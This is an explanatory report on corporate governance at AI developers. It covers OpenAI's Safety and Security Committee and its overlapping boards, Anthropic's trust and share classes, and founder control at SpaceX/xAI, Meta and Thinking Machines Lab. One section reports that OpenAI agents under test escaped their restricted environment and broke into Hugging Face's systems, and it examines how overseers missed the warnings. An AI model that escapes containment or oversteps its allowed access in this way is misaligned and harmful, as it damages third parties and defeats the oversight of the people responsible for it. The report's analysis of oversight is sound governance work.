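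| The company has audit, compensation and nominating committees made up solely of independent directors | No confirmation that they exist |
| People on both boards take yearly training on their duties | No confirmation |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board by October 28, 2026 | Christiano joined on September 9 |
| The company publishes a report on its mission at least once a year | None by early September |

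Christiano's appointment came seven weeks before the deadline. It clearly meets Delaware's condition, which calls for at least two Foundation directors who do not serve on the company's board. It is less clear whether it meets California's, which requires "at least one current NFP director" besides the SSC's chair to serve only on the Foundation's board ("NFP" is the nonprofit). If "current" means someone who was a director in October 2025, one of the seven people then on both boards had to give up a seat at the company, and none has. The number of shared directors has risen to nine. But even *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website very critical of the company, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, while calling it the bare minimum.

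OpenAI's first annual report appears to be late. The restructuring's first anniversary passed on October 28, and OpenAI does not seem to have published a report since Not For Private Gain looked for one. The report may also disappoint, because a public benefit corporation's board decides what to report about its public benefit, according to Ebrahim (2026) of Tufts University. Nine people would approve OpenAI's report as directors of the company and read it as directors of the Foundation.

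### Who counts as independent

Most of the company's directors must be independent. Independent directors can't be employees or managers, and must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". Read literally, this is stricter than the stock exchanges' tests, because almost any business tie could compromise someone's judgment. But the memorandum lets the company's own board decide who qualifies, and sets no limits on payments and no waiting period for former employees.

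OpenAI's October 2025 announcement, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*, called every Foundation director except Altman independent. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose which directors it now classes as independent and what standard it uses. Three of the nine voting directors neither work for OpenAI nor have a known business tie to it or its market. To have an independent majority of five, the board has to treat at least two of the five outside directors with such ties as independent.

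This promise will matter more if OpenAI sells shares to the public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. Because the Foundation chooses all the directors, OpenAI would probably qualify as a controlled company and could opt out of the stock exchanges' requirement for an independent majority. The requirement would then come mainly from its agreements with the two states.

### A rule that ignores profit

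The memorandum requires directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety or security matters, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The balancing normally required of public benefit corporations therefore does not apply to these decisions, and a director who voted to release a dangerous model because investors needed the revenue would violate the company's charter.

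A director can still make much the same argument in terms of the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Suppose a new model could speed up cancer research but also help criminals break into hospital computer systems. A director who wants to release it could argue that it would help patients and that OpenAI needs the revenue to stay ahead of less careful rivals. The director may sincerely believe both arguments, and can make them without mentioning stockholders.

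OpenAI has removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. Ebrahim told Fortune (2026) that the removal would make it hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety. Delaware's attorney general describes the mission more broadly, as including the technology's "safe development and distribution". Her reading would help in a dispute because she represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries under Delaware law.

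OpenAI also hasn't said publicly which decisions count as safety and security issues. Releasing a new model presumably counts. It is less clear whether a military contract does, or a decision to train a much larger model before the company knows how to monitor it.

### What the Safety and Security Committee has done

The SSC has an "effective approval right" (the memorandum's term) over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require extra precautions or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly get.

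In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. He said that many other times, its requests for more information before its final review had delayed the model. He reported no pushback from the company.

Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the committee's power is real, but OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A formal request for a delay could mean a two-day wait for missing test results or a three-month halt to fix a dangerous flaw. Managers may have accepted the delays because they respect the committee, or because the delays caused them little trouble. The real test would be whether they accepted a long delay to a finished product when a rival was about to release its own.

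The committee faced a different problem in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI staff had noticed odd behavior as early as May, according to Not For Private Gain, but did not understand its significance. In late June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that the tests could continue. After the break-in, OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own agents were responsible.

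OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had known about the earlier warning signs. Either it knew and misjudged the danger by letting the tests continue, or the company's system for informing it failed. The second explanation seems more likely, because the staff closest to the problem did not recognize how serious it was, but this is a guess. Sizov reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by September.

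California's attorney general has since sued both the Foundation and the company. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before it. These claims have not yet been tested in court. Suing the Foundation too makes it harder for the nonprofit to treat safety as the company's responsibility alone.

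The agents did their damage during testing, before anyone had proposed releasing the models. The SSC's authority covers developing models as well as releasing them, but the delays Kolter described came at or before a final review. A committee that concentrates on that stage will act too late to prevent this sort of accident.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes the company's safety measures at three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in restricted environments. When staff use a model internally, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behavior. After a public release, OpenAI tries to protect against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. None of the document's headings mentions the SSC. The committee could do the most good during research, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental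 models.

Christiano's arrival gives the committee a second specialist in AI safety. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He called these figures rough expressions of his beliefs, not the output of a model. He was encouraged that the committee's other members took the issue seriously, but wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee has not yet given outsiders much evidence of this kind.

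Christiano also works for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. The OpenAI Foundation said he would recuse himself there from all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI. This deals with the most obvious conflict, but the government loses an unusually well-qualified evaluator for this work.

### Why part-time directors depend on management

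The SSC's part-time members rely on reports that employees write and managers summarize. If engineers' warnings have to pass through three managers, and each manager passes on 70% of the warnings they receive, the committee will hear about only 34% of them (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). This can happen without any manager hiding anything, because one may think a software patch has fixed the problem and another may think a different team is dealing with it.

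Raw records would not help directors much. The agents involved in the July incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At ten seconds each, a director would need about 194 hours to look through them, or nearly five weeks of full-time work. Someone has to decide what the directors should review, and for now that is mostly the people whose work the directors are checking.

Kolter's right to information has the same weakness, because it mainly entitles him to what the company's directors receive. If a warning never reaches them, it probably won't reach him either. He can ask for more, but he has to know what to ask about.

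The chief executive can also reorganize the teams that produce the evidence. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Even an ordinary reorganization could leave the committee without the people who used to answer its questions.

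### Staff, lawyers and auditors

The Foundation already has the legal right to a team for the SSC and could get one quickly if its directors wanted it. Under the memorandum, the company must provide the employees, research and AI models that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of anyone at the Foundation dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation announced its first full-time hires in March 2026, largely to support its grants, and still had no chief executive in September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research staff, so he may not have meant that the Foundation has no part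 in oversight, but his description of it as a grantmaker is consistent with its hiring.

Employees on loan from the company would know its systems well, but they would eventually go back to working for the managers they had been checking. The Foundation would do better to hire some people of its own. Twenty specialists at $1 million a year each would cost $20 million a year, or 2% of the $1 billion the Foundation planned to spend in a year.

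The committee also needs a lawyer who doesn't work for the company. If management insists that the SSC has no authority to stop a test, Kolter should be able to get advice from someone who doesn't also advise management. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the Foundation's board has its own counsel. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers are currently responsible for the yearly training for people on both boards.

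Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, has proposed that AI developers set up an internal audit team that reports to the board. Banks and other large companies already have such teams. The auditors are employees, but a committee of directors approves their plans and has a say in hiring and dismissing their head, so managers can't easily hide what the auditors find.

At OpenAI, auditors might pick twenty cases in which an agent broke its restrictions and trace each report to see who saw it, whether the fix worked and whether the SSC heard about it. If the auditors independently caught half of all serious warnings, the committee in the earlier example would learn of about 67% of them instead of 34%.

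Auditors mostly check whether people follow the rules, which is of limited use if the rules are bad. If OpenAI's procedures allowed staff to resume a risky test after a quick repair, an audit could find no violations. The auditors would also have to understand AI well enough to notice a misleading test, and OpenAI's research teams want to hire the same people. A large company's auditors would normally report to its audit committee, but at OpenAI that committee would belong to the company's board, so the auditors should report to the SSC on safety.

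Outside experts could fill some of the gap. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, announced that four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Its protocols cover discussions with employees and how to resolve disputes. If the assessors can also take a finding straight to Kolter, the committee will have a source of information that doesn't pass through OpenAI's managers.

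### Would separate boards work better?

Overlapping boards have advantages. A director who sits on both hears about budgets, product plans and deals with computing suppliers while the company is still discussing them. A separate Foundation board would learn about many of these later, from summaries. The shared directors can also raise the nonprofit's mission before the company commits to a plan.

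Separate boards can also deadlock. The Foundation might want to stop a project that the company's directors regard as safe, and the two boards could spend weeks arguing over whose authority applied while the project went ahead. Nine people serve on both boards, so each is very likely to support the other's decisions. This may partly explain why Kolter met no pushback when he asked for delays.

The purpose of having two boards is to allow some disagreement between them. Suppose six of the nine shared directors approve a plan to save money by monitoring AI agents less closely, and an agent then causes serious damage. The Foundation should ask whether those six ought to keep their seats on the company's board. But they also hold six of the Foundation's eleven votes, so they can block any change unless some of them recuse themselves or vote against their own interests.

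Fully separating the two boards would go too far, at least until the Foundation has its own staff. A Foundation board of outsiders, with no analysts and no seats on the company's board, would know even less than the current one. It might approve whatever management proposed, or act on weak evidence, as the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 partly did.

The Foundation would keep most of the benefits of overlap if a majority of its directors served only on its own board. If four of the nine shared directors gave up their company seats, the Foundation would have six directors of its own and five shared with the company. The six could outvote the five, who would still tell them what was happening at the company. The Foundation could then appoint four new people to the company's board.

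Altman should be one of the four, though he would need to leave the Foundation's board instead of the company's. Many chief executives sit on their own company's board, where they can explain their plans and answer questions. Giving Altman a vote on who oversees him is much harder to justify. If he gave up his Foundation seat and three other shared directors left the company's board, the Foundation would have five directors who aren't on the company's board and five who are, so it would need one more outsider for a majority.

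## Who can overrule management at Anthropic?

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), who have no seats on the board themselves, elect four of its seven directors, enough to outvote or dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. But one of those four seats fell vacant in May 2026 and was apparently still vacant when the company went public in November. Until the trust fills it, the three remaining directors it elected can't win a contested vote without another director's support. The company's seven founders control most other stockholder votes, and they may be able to overrule the trust if the employees agree.

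### The seven seats

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after a record $81.3 billion offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is the company's president and chairs the board, are the two inside directors. Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital holds a third seat. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan hold three of the four seats filled by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. When Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment, it didn't say who had chosen him, but loops worked out by elimination that it must have been the trust.

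Jay Kreps held the trust's fourth seat until he resigned. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes how the trust gained seats in stages. The trust had held a majority for only about five weeks when Kreps left. Anthropic's *Announcements* page showed no new director in the weeks before the listing.

The listing also changed who controls Razavi's seat. Holders of preferred stock, which venture investors usually buy, used to elect one director, and common stockholders elected two. Stockholders now fill all three seats by general vote. The founders hold 50.1% of that vote, so they control all three appointments (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Razavi still works for an investor, but the founders can now replace her.

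### When the board splits three to three

According to loops, the chief executive breaks tied board votes, as long as he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. This rule comes from the charter in force in early October. loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before listing, so the rule may have changed.

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that might help criminals attack power grids, and its managers ask the board to approve the release. The Amodeis and Razavi vote to release it, but the trust's three directors want to wait for more tests.

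| The trust's fourth seat | For release | For waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled by someone who wants to wait | 3 | 4 | Anthropic waits |
| Empty, and the chief executive breaks ties | 3 | 3 | Anthropic releases the model |
| Empty, and nobody breaks ties | 3 | 3 | The proposal fails and Anthropic waits |
| Empty, but Razavi also wants to wait | 2 | 4 | Anthropic waits |

A tied proposal normally fails, which favors caution whenever managers need the board's permission. The chief executive's tie-breaking vote removes that protection. If managers don't need permission and the trust's directors have to propose a halt, a tie defeats their proposal whether or not the chief executive has a tie-breaking vote.

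It matters, then, whether a release has to go to the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement that it must. OpenAI's agreement with California is clearer because it gives a committee of the nonprofit's board the authority to halt a release.

A vote on dismissing Amodei would work differently. He would have an obvious conflict of interest and could not break the tie, but a three-to-three vote would still leave him in his job. If he left the room, the trust's directors would win three to two. If his sister left too, they would win three to one, but only four directors would remain. Delaware's default rule requires a majority of all the board's seats to be present for a vote, which here means four directors, so Razavi could prevent the vote by walking out.

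Razavi therefore has about as much influence over a dispute with the chief executive as Ilya Sutskever had at OpenAI in 2023. She works for a firm that profits when Anthropic grows, and the founders can give her seat to someone else. Neither fact means she would side with Amodei, but the trust was supposed to make the outcome of such a dispute independent of any investor.

The trustees could end this problem by filling the seat. They may be struggling to find someone who is qualified, available and free of conflicts, but the chief executive keeps the advantage until they appoint someone.

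### Five classes of stock

Anthropic has separated votes from ownership more than most companies have. The table draws on Anthropic's registration statement and Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
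| F | A company owned by the founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes, including those for the other directors | No |
| E | Employees, except the founders | A few limited matters | No |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

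The founders' power comes mainly from their single Class F share. The seven founders (Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah) decide as a group how to vote it. If most of them can't agree, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders. Dario Amodei therefore can't use the share alone, and four of his co-founders could vote him off the board.

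Without Class F, the founders would have little voting power. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares. The 846.8 million shares Anthropic put into a fund for public benefit are about 5% of the company, so each founder's stake must be roughly 1.4%, and the seven together own about 10%. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* cited an earlier estimate of about 2% for Amodei, one of the smallest stakes in recent decades for a founder taking a company public as its chief executive.

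The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity. This won't reduce their control, because a founder can give away up to 98% of their shares and keep a say over Class F. Issuing new stock doesn't dilute Class F either.

Two charities that own Anthropic stock have irrevocably given Amodei the right to vote their shares, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). While the founders agree, these votes hardly matter because Class F already outweighs all other shares. They would matter mainly after Class F ends or if the founders were deadlocked, since Class F would then follow the Class A vote.

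Class F ends once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Four of the seven founders could therefore leave, and the other three would still control 50.1% of the general vote. Once Class F ends, ordinary stockholders would decide who fills the three seats that the trust doesn't control. KSL reports that the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so stockholders could fill those seats only gradually.

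### Who can remove a director or the chief executive

The trust can remove and replace the directors it elects, and a majority of the founders can do the same with the remaining three. The directors can't vote a colleague off the board, because Delaware law leaves that to stockholders in an ordinary corporation. OpenAI's directors could remove Altman from their board in 2023 because it was the board of a nonprofit.

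Public investors can't remove anyone while Class F exists. Even if every Class A holder voted the same way, they would lose 49.9% to 50.1%. Anthropic warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

Only the board can dismiss the chief executive. Under the registration statement, the trust and its trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions, but the trust seems able to do so only through the directors it elects.

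If the trustees wanted to remove Amodei, they would first have to persuade their directors. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace them and fill the vacant seat, and the four new directors would have enough votes to dismiss him. This would be slow and very public. The trustees would need four capable people willing to join the board of one of the world's most valuable companies mainly to fire its founder, and the new directors would know less about the company than those they replaced.

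Anthropic must notify the trust before it takes certain steps. loops gives two examples, transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Advance notice is useful because replacing directors takes time, but a model can do harm without being transferred, as OpenAI's agents did while OpenAI was testing them.

Amodei would probably stay on the board even if he lost his job, because the founders control his seat. At OpenAI, Altman lost his job and his board seat at once and still returned as chief executive within five days. A new chief executive at Anthropic would then have to work with Amodei on the board, his sister as chair, and their co-founders holding half the general votes. Quigley and Hambrick found that new chief executives changed less while their predecessor chaired the board, and probably few of the predecessors they studied had as much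 power as Amodei would.

### Who can remove the trust

Anthropic has changed the rules on who can overrule management more than once. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier charter, reports that changing the trust's powers required a set level of stockholder support and the approval of at least 75% of the board. On a full board of seven, that meant six directors, so any two could have blocked a change, which would have given the trust's directors an effective veto.

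By October 2026, loops had found nothing in the charter that let other stockholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent and large majorities of several other classes. loops guessed that any way to dissolve the trust would be in the agreement that created it, which was then secret. Anthropic has since filed the trust and founder agreements as exhibits to its registration statement, according to Rijo.

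Mowshowitz concluded from the registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. On this reading, the founders can't end the trust's influence without the employees. Employees get this power through Class E, which they lose if they go to work for a rival. Investors, who might have the strongest financial reason to weaken the trust, don't get Class E.

It is hard to know how employees would use that power. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to bring Altman back in 2023. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees could help reverse a similar firing by voting, which is much less risky for them.

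Anthropic's employees also own stock and work for the people whom the trust is meant to check. But many AI researchers have strong views on safety, and they may have seen model test results that investors and the public have not. They might well refuse to help the founders if the trustees were trying to stop a dangerous project. The trustees would need to explain themselves quickly, which OpenAI's directors failed to do.

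The registration statement also covers the possibility that the Class T share ends up with someone who isn't bound by Anthropic's mission. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. This protection is weak because only stockholders could sue to enforce it.

### The brother, the sister and the committees

Daniela Amodei chairs the board that supervises her brother, Dario, and is also an executive in the company he runs. Being his sister may help her advise him privately, since siblings can be very frank with each other and she may know better than anyone when he is wrong. But if employees accused him of hiding a safety problem, the chair would normally also help decide when the board met, what it read and who investigated. Strine used a director's brother as his example of a person nobody would trust to investigate that director.

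She also sits on the nominating and corporate governance committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to do this work, which would keep an executive off the committee, but Anthropic uses the exemption for controlled companies. KSL attributes Anthropic's controlled status to the trust's power over the board. The trust, which exists partly to check the executives, is therefore also the reason an executive can sit on the committee.

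Her seat on the committee gives her less influence than it would at an ordinary company, because the trust chooses four directors and the founders control the other three. But nominating committees often recommend who should serve on the board's other committees, and Kim's results suggest that executives should stay out of those decisions. Anthropic's committee could also suggest candidates to the trust. Anthropic could give up the exemption without weakening its protection from investors, because neither the trust's nor the founders' share of the board depends on it.

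Hastings is the lead independent director, which gives the outside directors someone other than Daniela Amodei to organize them. OpenAI's outside directors had no comparable leader in 2023. The founders can't remove Hastings, because he holds one of the trust's seats. He can meet with Liddell, Narasimhan and Razavi without the Amodeis, and together the four can outvote the siblings four to two. But Hastings has only one vote, so he needs all three of the others to win a contested decision.

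Narasimhan and Liddell, the only members of the safety and risk committee, both hold trust seats, which should make it easier for them to disagree with management. But if they disagree with each other, the committee has no majority. The trust could give its empty board seat to an AI safety researcher who would also join this committee. This would give the committee a third vote and some technical knowledge, and the trust would regain its majority on the board.

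### How independent are the trustees?

Four of the trust's five seats were filled as of October. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity, and used to be a managing director at GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July, and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. None of the four has had a career in AI safety research, although the registration statement lists it first among the trustees' fields of expertise.

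The founders helped select the first trustees. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, and each serves a one-year term. The chief executive can't dismiss a trustee, so a trustee has more freedom to oppose him than a director who owes her seat to the founders. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could either help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. A group that picks its own members tends to choose people it likes, so the founders' influence may last well beyond the first trustees.

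When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment, it described the trustees as independent of management and investors and noted that they hold no equity in the company. They therefore lose no money directly if a model is delayed. This is an advantage over OpenAI's nonprofit, whose wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's value.

The case of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, is more worrying. He left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). He went from choosing the directors who oversee management to working in management, much as Fidji Simo did at OpenAI. Unless the company arranged the job very quickly, he was probably still a trustee when talks about it began. A year's wait before taking a job at the company would make as much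 sense for trustees as for directors.

Donations could create a subtler conflict of interest. Anthropic's public benefit fund will give money to philanthropic organizations. Its 5% of the company is worth about $75 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The founders will also give away most of their fortunes. Shah and Fontaine run nonprofits, which usually need donors, and they might hesitate to fight people who are about to become some of the largest donors in the world. It is unknown whether either organization will seek this money, but even the hope of a gift can matter, as it did in the Oracle case. The fund could rule out grants to organizations that trustees lead.

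Stubbs has a smaller tie to Anthropic. As an adviser to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, he helped secure access to AI models including Anthropic's Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). He left that role less than three weeks before becoming a trustee. Helping a university obtain software gives him no obvious reason to favor Anthropic's managers, and he would know what it is like to be a customer.

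It is unclear how much the trustees know about the company's work. They advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, so executives presumably tell them a good deal. But the trustees have other jobs and are further from the work than the company's part-time directors, who themselves depend on what managers tell them. To judge whether the directors are doing their job, trustees need some way to hear from the staff who test the models.

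### Protection from investors, and from the founders

Anthropic argues for the trust on the grounds that ordinary corporate rules work badly for rare but extreme events. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives the example of making sure that the company's leaders have reason "to carefully evaluate future models for catastrophic risks" instead of trying above all to be first to market. According to KSL, the company also considers the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

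Together, the trust and the founders shield the company well from its investors. If a hedge fund bought 5% of the Class A shares and demanded that Anthropic release its models faster, it would have about 2.5% of the general vote and no say over the trust's four seats. Amazon and Google couldn't help it with their Class N shares, which have no vote. At most listed companies, a fund with a 5% stake could threaten to replace several directors.

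The arrangement also divides power between the founders, who can't appoint a majority of the board, and the trustees, who can't decide general stockholder votes. A reckless chief executive would have to worry about the trust, and foolish trustees couldn't easily give control of the company to someone else.

Critics doubt that power is divided as evenly as it appears. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely. The trust has no expiry date and should gain power once enough founders leave, but the founders can keep their majority as long as any three remain. If AI advances as quickly as Anthropic's leaders expect, the most dangerous decisions will come while the founders are still in charge.

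The founders also have a financial interest. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, each founder's stake is worth about $21 billion. Even after giving away 80%, each would have about $4 billion, and a delay that cut Anthropic's value by a tenth would cost each of them more than $400 million. Their pledges suggest that they care far more about safety than about the money. But a company usually has a board partly so that the public doesn't have to rely on its leaders' good intentions.

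Anthropic's structure would therefore work best in a dispute where the founders and the trustees side against investors. It is much less certain to work if the founders want to take a risk that the trustees think is too great. The trustees have the legal power to appoint a majority that would stop the founders, but they have left one of their four seats empty, and the founders might be able to appeal to the employees.

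## What can directors do when a founder controls the votes?

A founder who holds most of the votes can replace any director who opposes them. So a director may pass every legal test of independence and still be unable to resist the founder for long. Delaware's courts don't treat this power alone as a reason to doubt a director's independence, as the Martha Stewart case showed.

A founder controls the votes at two of the largest AI developers, Meta and SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026. Anthropic's founders also hold a majority of the general vote, but a trust fills most of that company's board seats. Meta and SpaceX have no such trust. Their directors can still investigate, resign or refuse to approve a deal. These steps have sometimes worked at other companies, mostly where a court or outside stockholders could support the directors.

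### SpaceX and xAI

Musk has about 82% of the votes at SpaceX, which went public in June 2026. According to its prospectus, the *S-1/A*, Class B shares carry ten votes each and the public's Class A shares carry one. Class B holders alone elect at least 51% of the directors, and all voting stockholders together elect the rest. Musk has enough votes to win both elections. He can also remove any other director without giving a reason by signing a written consent, with no meeting or notice.

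SpaceX's board can't dismiss Musk, because only a majority of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, chair or director, and he holds 91.6% of them. Governance experts cited in Gujarat Samachar's *SpaceX IPO filing says only Elon Musk can remove Elon Musk* thought this went further than usual, because boards normally keep the formal power to dismiss even a founder. Musk himself once said on a Tesla earnings call that he didn't want so much control that the board couldn't fire him if he went "crazy", according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026).

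About a fifth of all SpaceX votes come from shares that Musk can already vote but has not yet earned. He keeps a billion of them only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values, the highest $7.5 trillion, and a million people live in a permanent colony on Mars. At Tesla, he can't vote such shares until he meets the targets, The Texas Lawbook reports.

Musk could also sell down to less than 4% of the company and still choose most of the board, provided the other Class B holders kept their shares. This is because Class B holders elect a majority of the directors however few Class B shares remain. CII (2026), a group of pension funds and other large investors, objected that these rights never expire. It wants shares with such rights to become ordinary shares within seven years unless each class of stockholder votes to extend the rights.

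| Director | Ties to Musk and his companies | SpaceX's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Founder, chief executive and chair | Inside director |
| Gwynne Shotwell | President of SpaceX; Musk has set her salary | Inside director |
| Antonio Gracias | Runs Valor, which leases equipment to xAI; former Tesla director | Not listed as independent |
| Luke Nosek | Co-founder of PayPal, where Musk also worked | Independent |
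| Ira Ehrenpreis | Tesla director | Independent |
| Randy Glein | Runs DFJ Growth, a SpaceX investor; observer on the board from 2009 | Independent |
| Steve Jurvetson | Tesla director from 2009 to 2020 | Independent |
| Roelof Botha (joined June 2026) | Musk recruited him to PayPal in 2000 | Independent |
| Donald Harrison (left November 2026) | Executive at Google, a SpaceX investor and business partner | Independent |

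Without Harrison, five of the eight directors are formally independent. *Roelof Botha joins SpaceX board* (Gibson, 2026) describes Botha, the newest of the five, as a long-time ally of Musk. According to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX扩大董事会* (2026), Botha spent most of his career at Sequoia Capital, which invested in SpaceX and two other Musk companies and helped fund Musk's purchase of Twitter. These ties do not disqualify him under Nasdaq's rules. WHBL reports that SpaceX also considered Ehrenpreis's Tesla ties before it classed him as independent.

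Gracias has the largest conflict. Three leases commit xAI's subsidiaries to pay his firm, Valor, about $20.2 billion for computing equipment, and the subsidiaries paid $1.9 billion of that in the first four months of 2026. If Gracias annoyed Musk over Musk's pay, Valor might not get the next lease. Yet he sits with Ehrenpreis and Nosek on the committee that oversees that pay and recommends board candidates. Nasdaq normally reserves those seats for independent directors, but SpaceX uses the exemption for controlled companies.

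The audit committee is in a better position to resist. It has to approve or reject most new deals worth over $120,000 between SpaceX and its insiders, so it should see any further lease from Valor. Its members, Glein, Jurvetson and Botha, can hire whatever advisers they think necessary, though they too depend on Musk for their seats.

SpaceX's prospectus does not describe a committee for AI safety. Most of the outside directors are venture capitalists, and none of their biographies mentions AI safety research. Nosek probably comes closest, because he sat on the board of the AI company DeepMind before Google bought it.

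These directors also never had to defend the purchase of xAI as a listed company's board would, because SpaceX completed it four months before its public offering. The D&O Diary's *The SpaceX xAI Merger* (2026) notes that a merger of two Musk companies would ordinarily involve an independent committee, outside advisers and a stockholder vote if the public owned shares.

### Meta and Thinking Machines Lab

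Mark Zuckerberg has roughly 60% of the votes at Meta, enough to elect or defeat any candidate in the annual election of directors. Meta is a controlled company but has kept a mostly independent board by choice, according to Multibagg's summary of a Reuters report. The directors have the formal power to dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could then replace them with people who would reappoint him.

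A committee of directors can fail to protect other stockholders when one of its members is on the founder's side. In 2016, Zuckerberg wanted Facebook, now Meta, to issue nonvoting shares so that he could give away stock and keep control. A committee of three directors negotiated with him on the other stockholders' behalf. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who is now on OpenAI's boards, chaired it. Stockholders sued, and their court filings revealed that another member, the investor Marc Andreessen, had been texting Zuckerberg advice during the negotiations. Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, days before the trial.

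Mira Murati, who founded the AI company Thinking Machines Lab after leaving OpenAI, may not need to replace directors to win a board vote. The Information reported in 2025 that her vote on the company's board counted for one more than all the other directors' votes combined. If four other directors all opposed her, she would win five to four. As a private company, Thinking Machines did not have to publish these terms, and they may have changed since.

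When a founder controls the votes, directors can only advise, but staff can still leave. Two of Murati's co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went to OpenAI in January 2026, and no board vote could have kept them.

### How Tesla's directors negotiated Musk's pay

*Tornetta v. Musk*, a case about Tesla, is the most detailed judicial study of directors' ties to a chief executive. Musk owned about 22% of the company in 2018, when its board granted him options to buy roughly another 10%, later valued at $56 billion. Richard Tornetta, a stockholder with nine shares, sued. In January 2024, after a trial, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled that Musk had controlled the transaction even without a majority of the votes, and that the pay was unfair to Tesla.

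McCormick found that none of the directors on Tesla's compensation committee was independent of Musk. ProMarket describes evidence that Gracias, the "lead" director, and Musk had stayed at each other's homes, taken family vacations together and "spent Christmas together". They also had long-standing business ties. Robyn Denholm, who later became Tesla's chair, got most of her wealth from the Tesla stock she had received for serving as a director.

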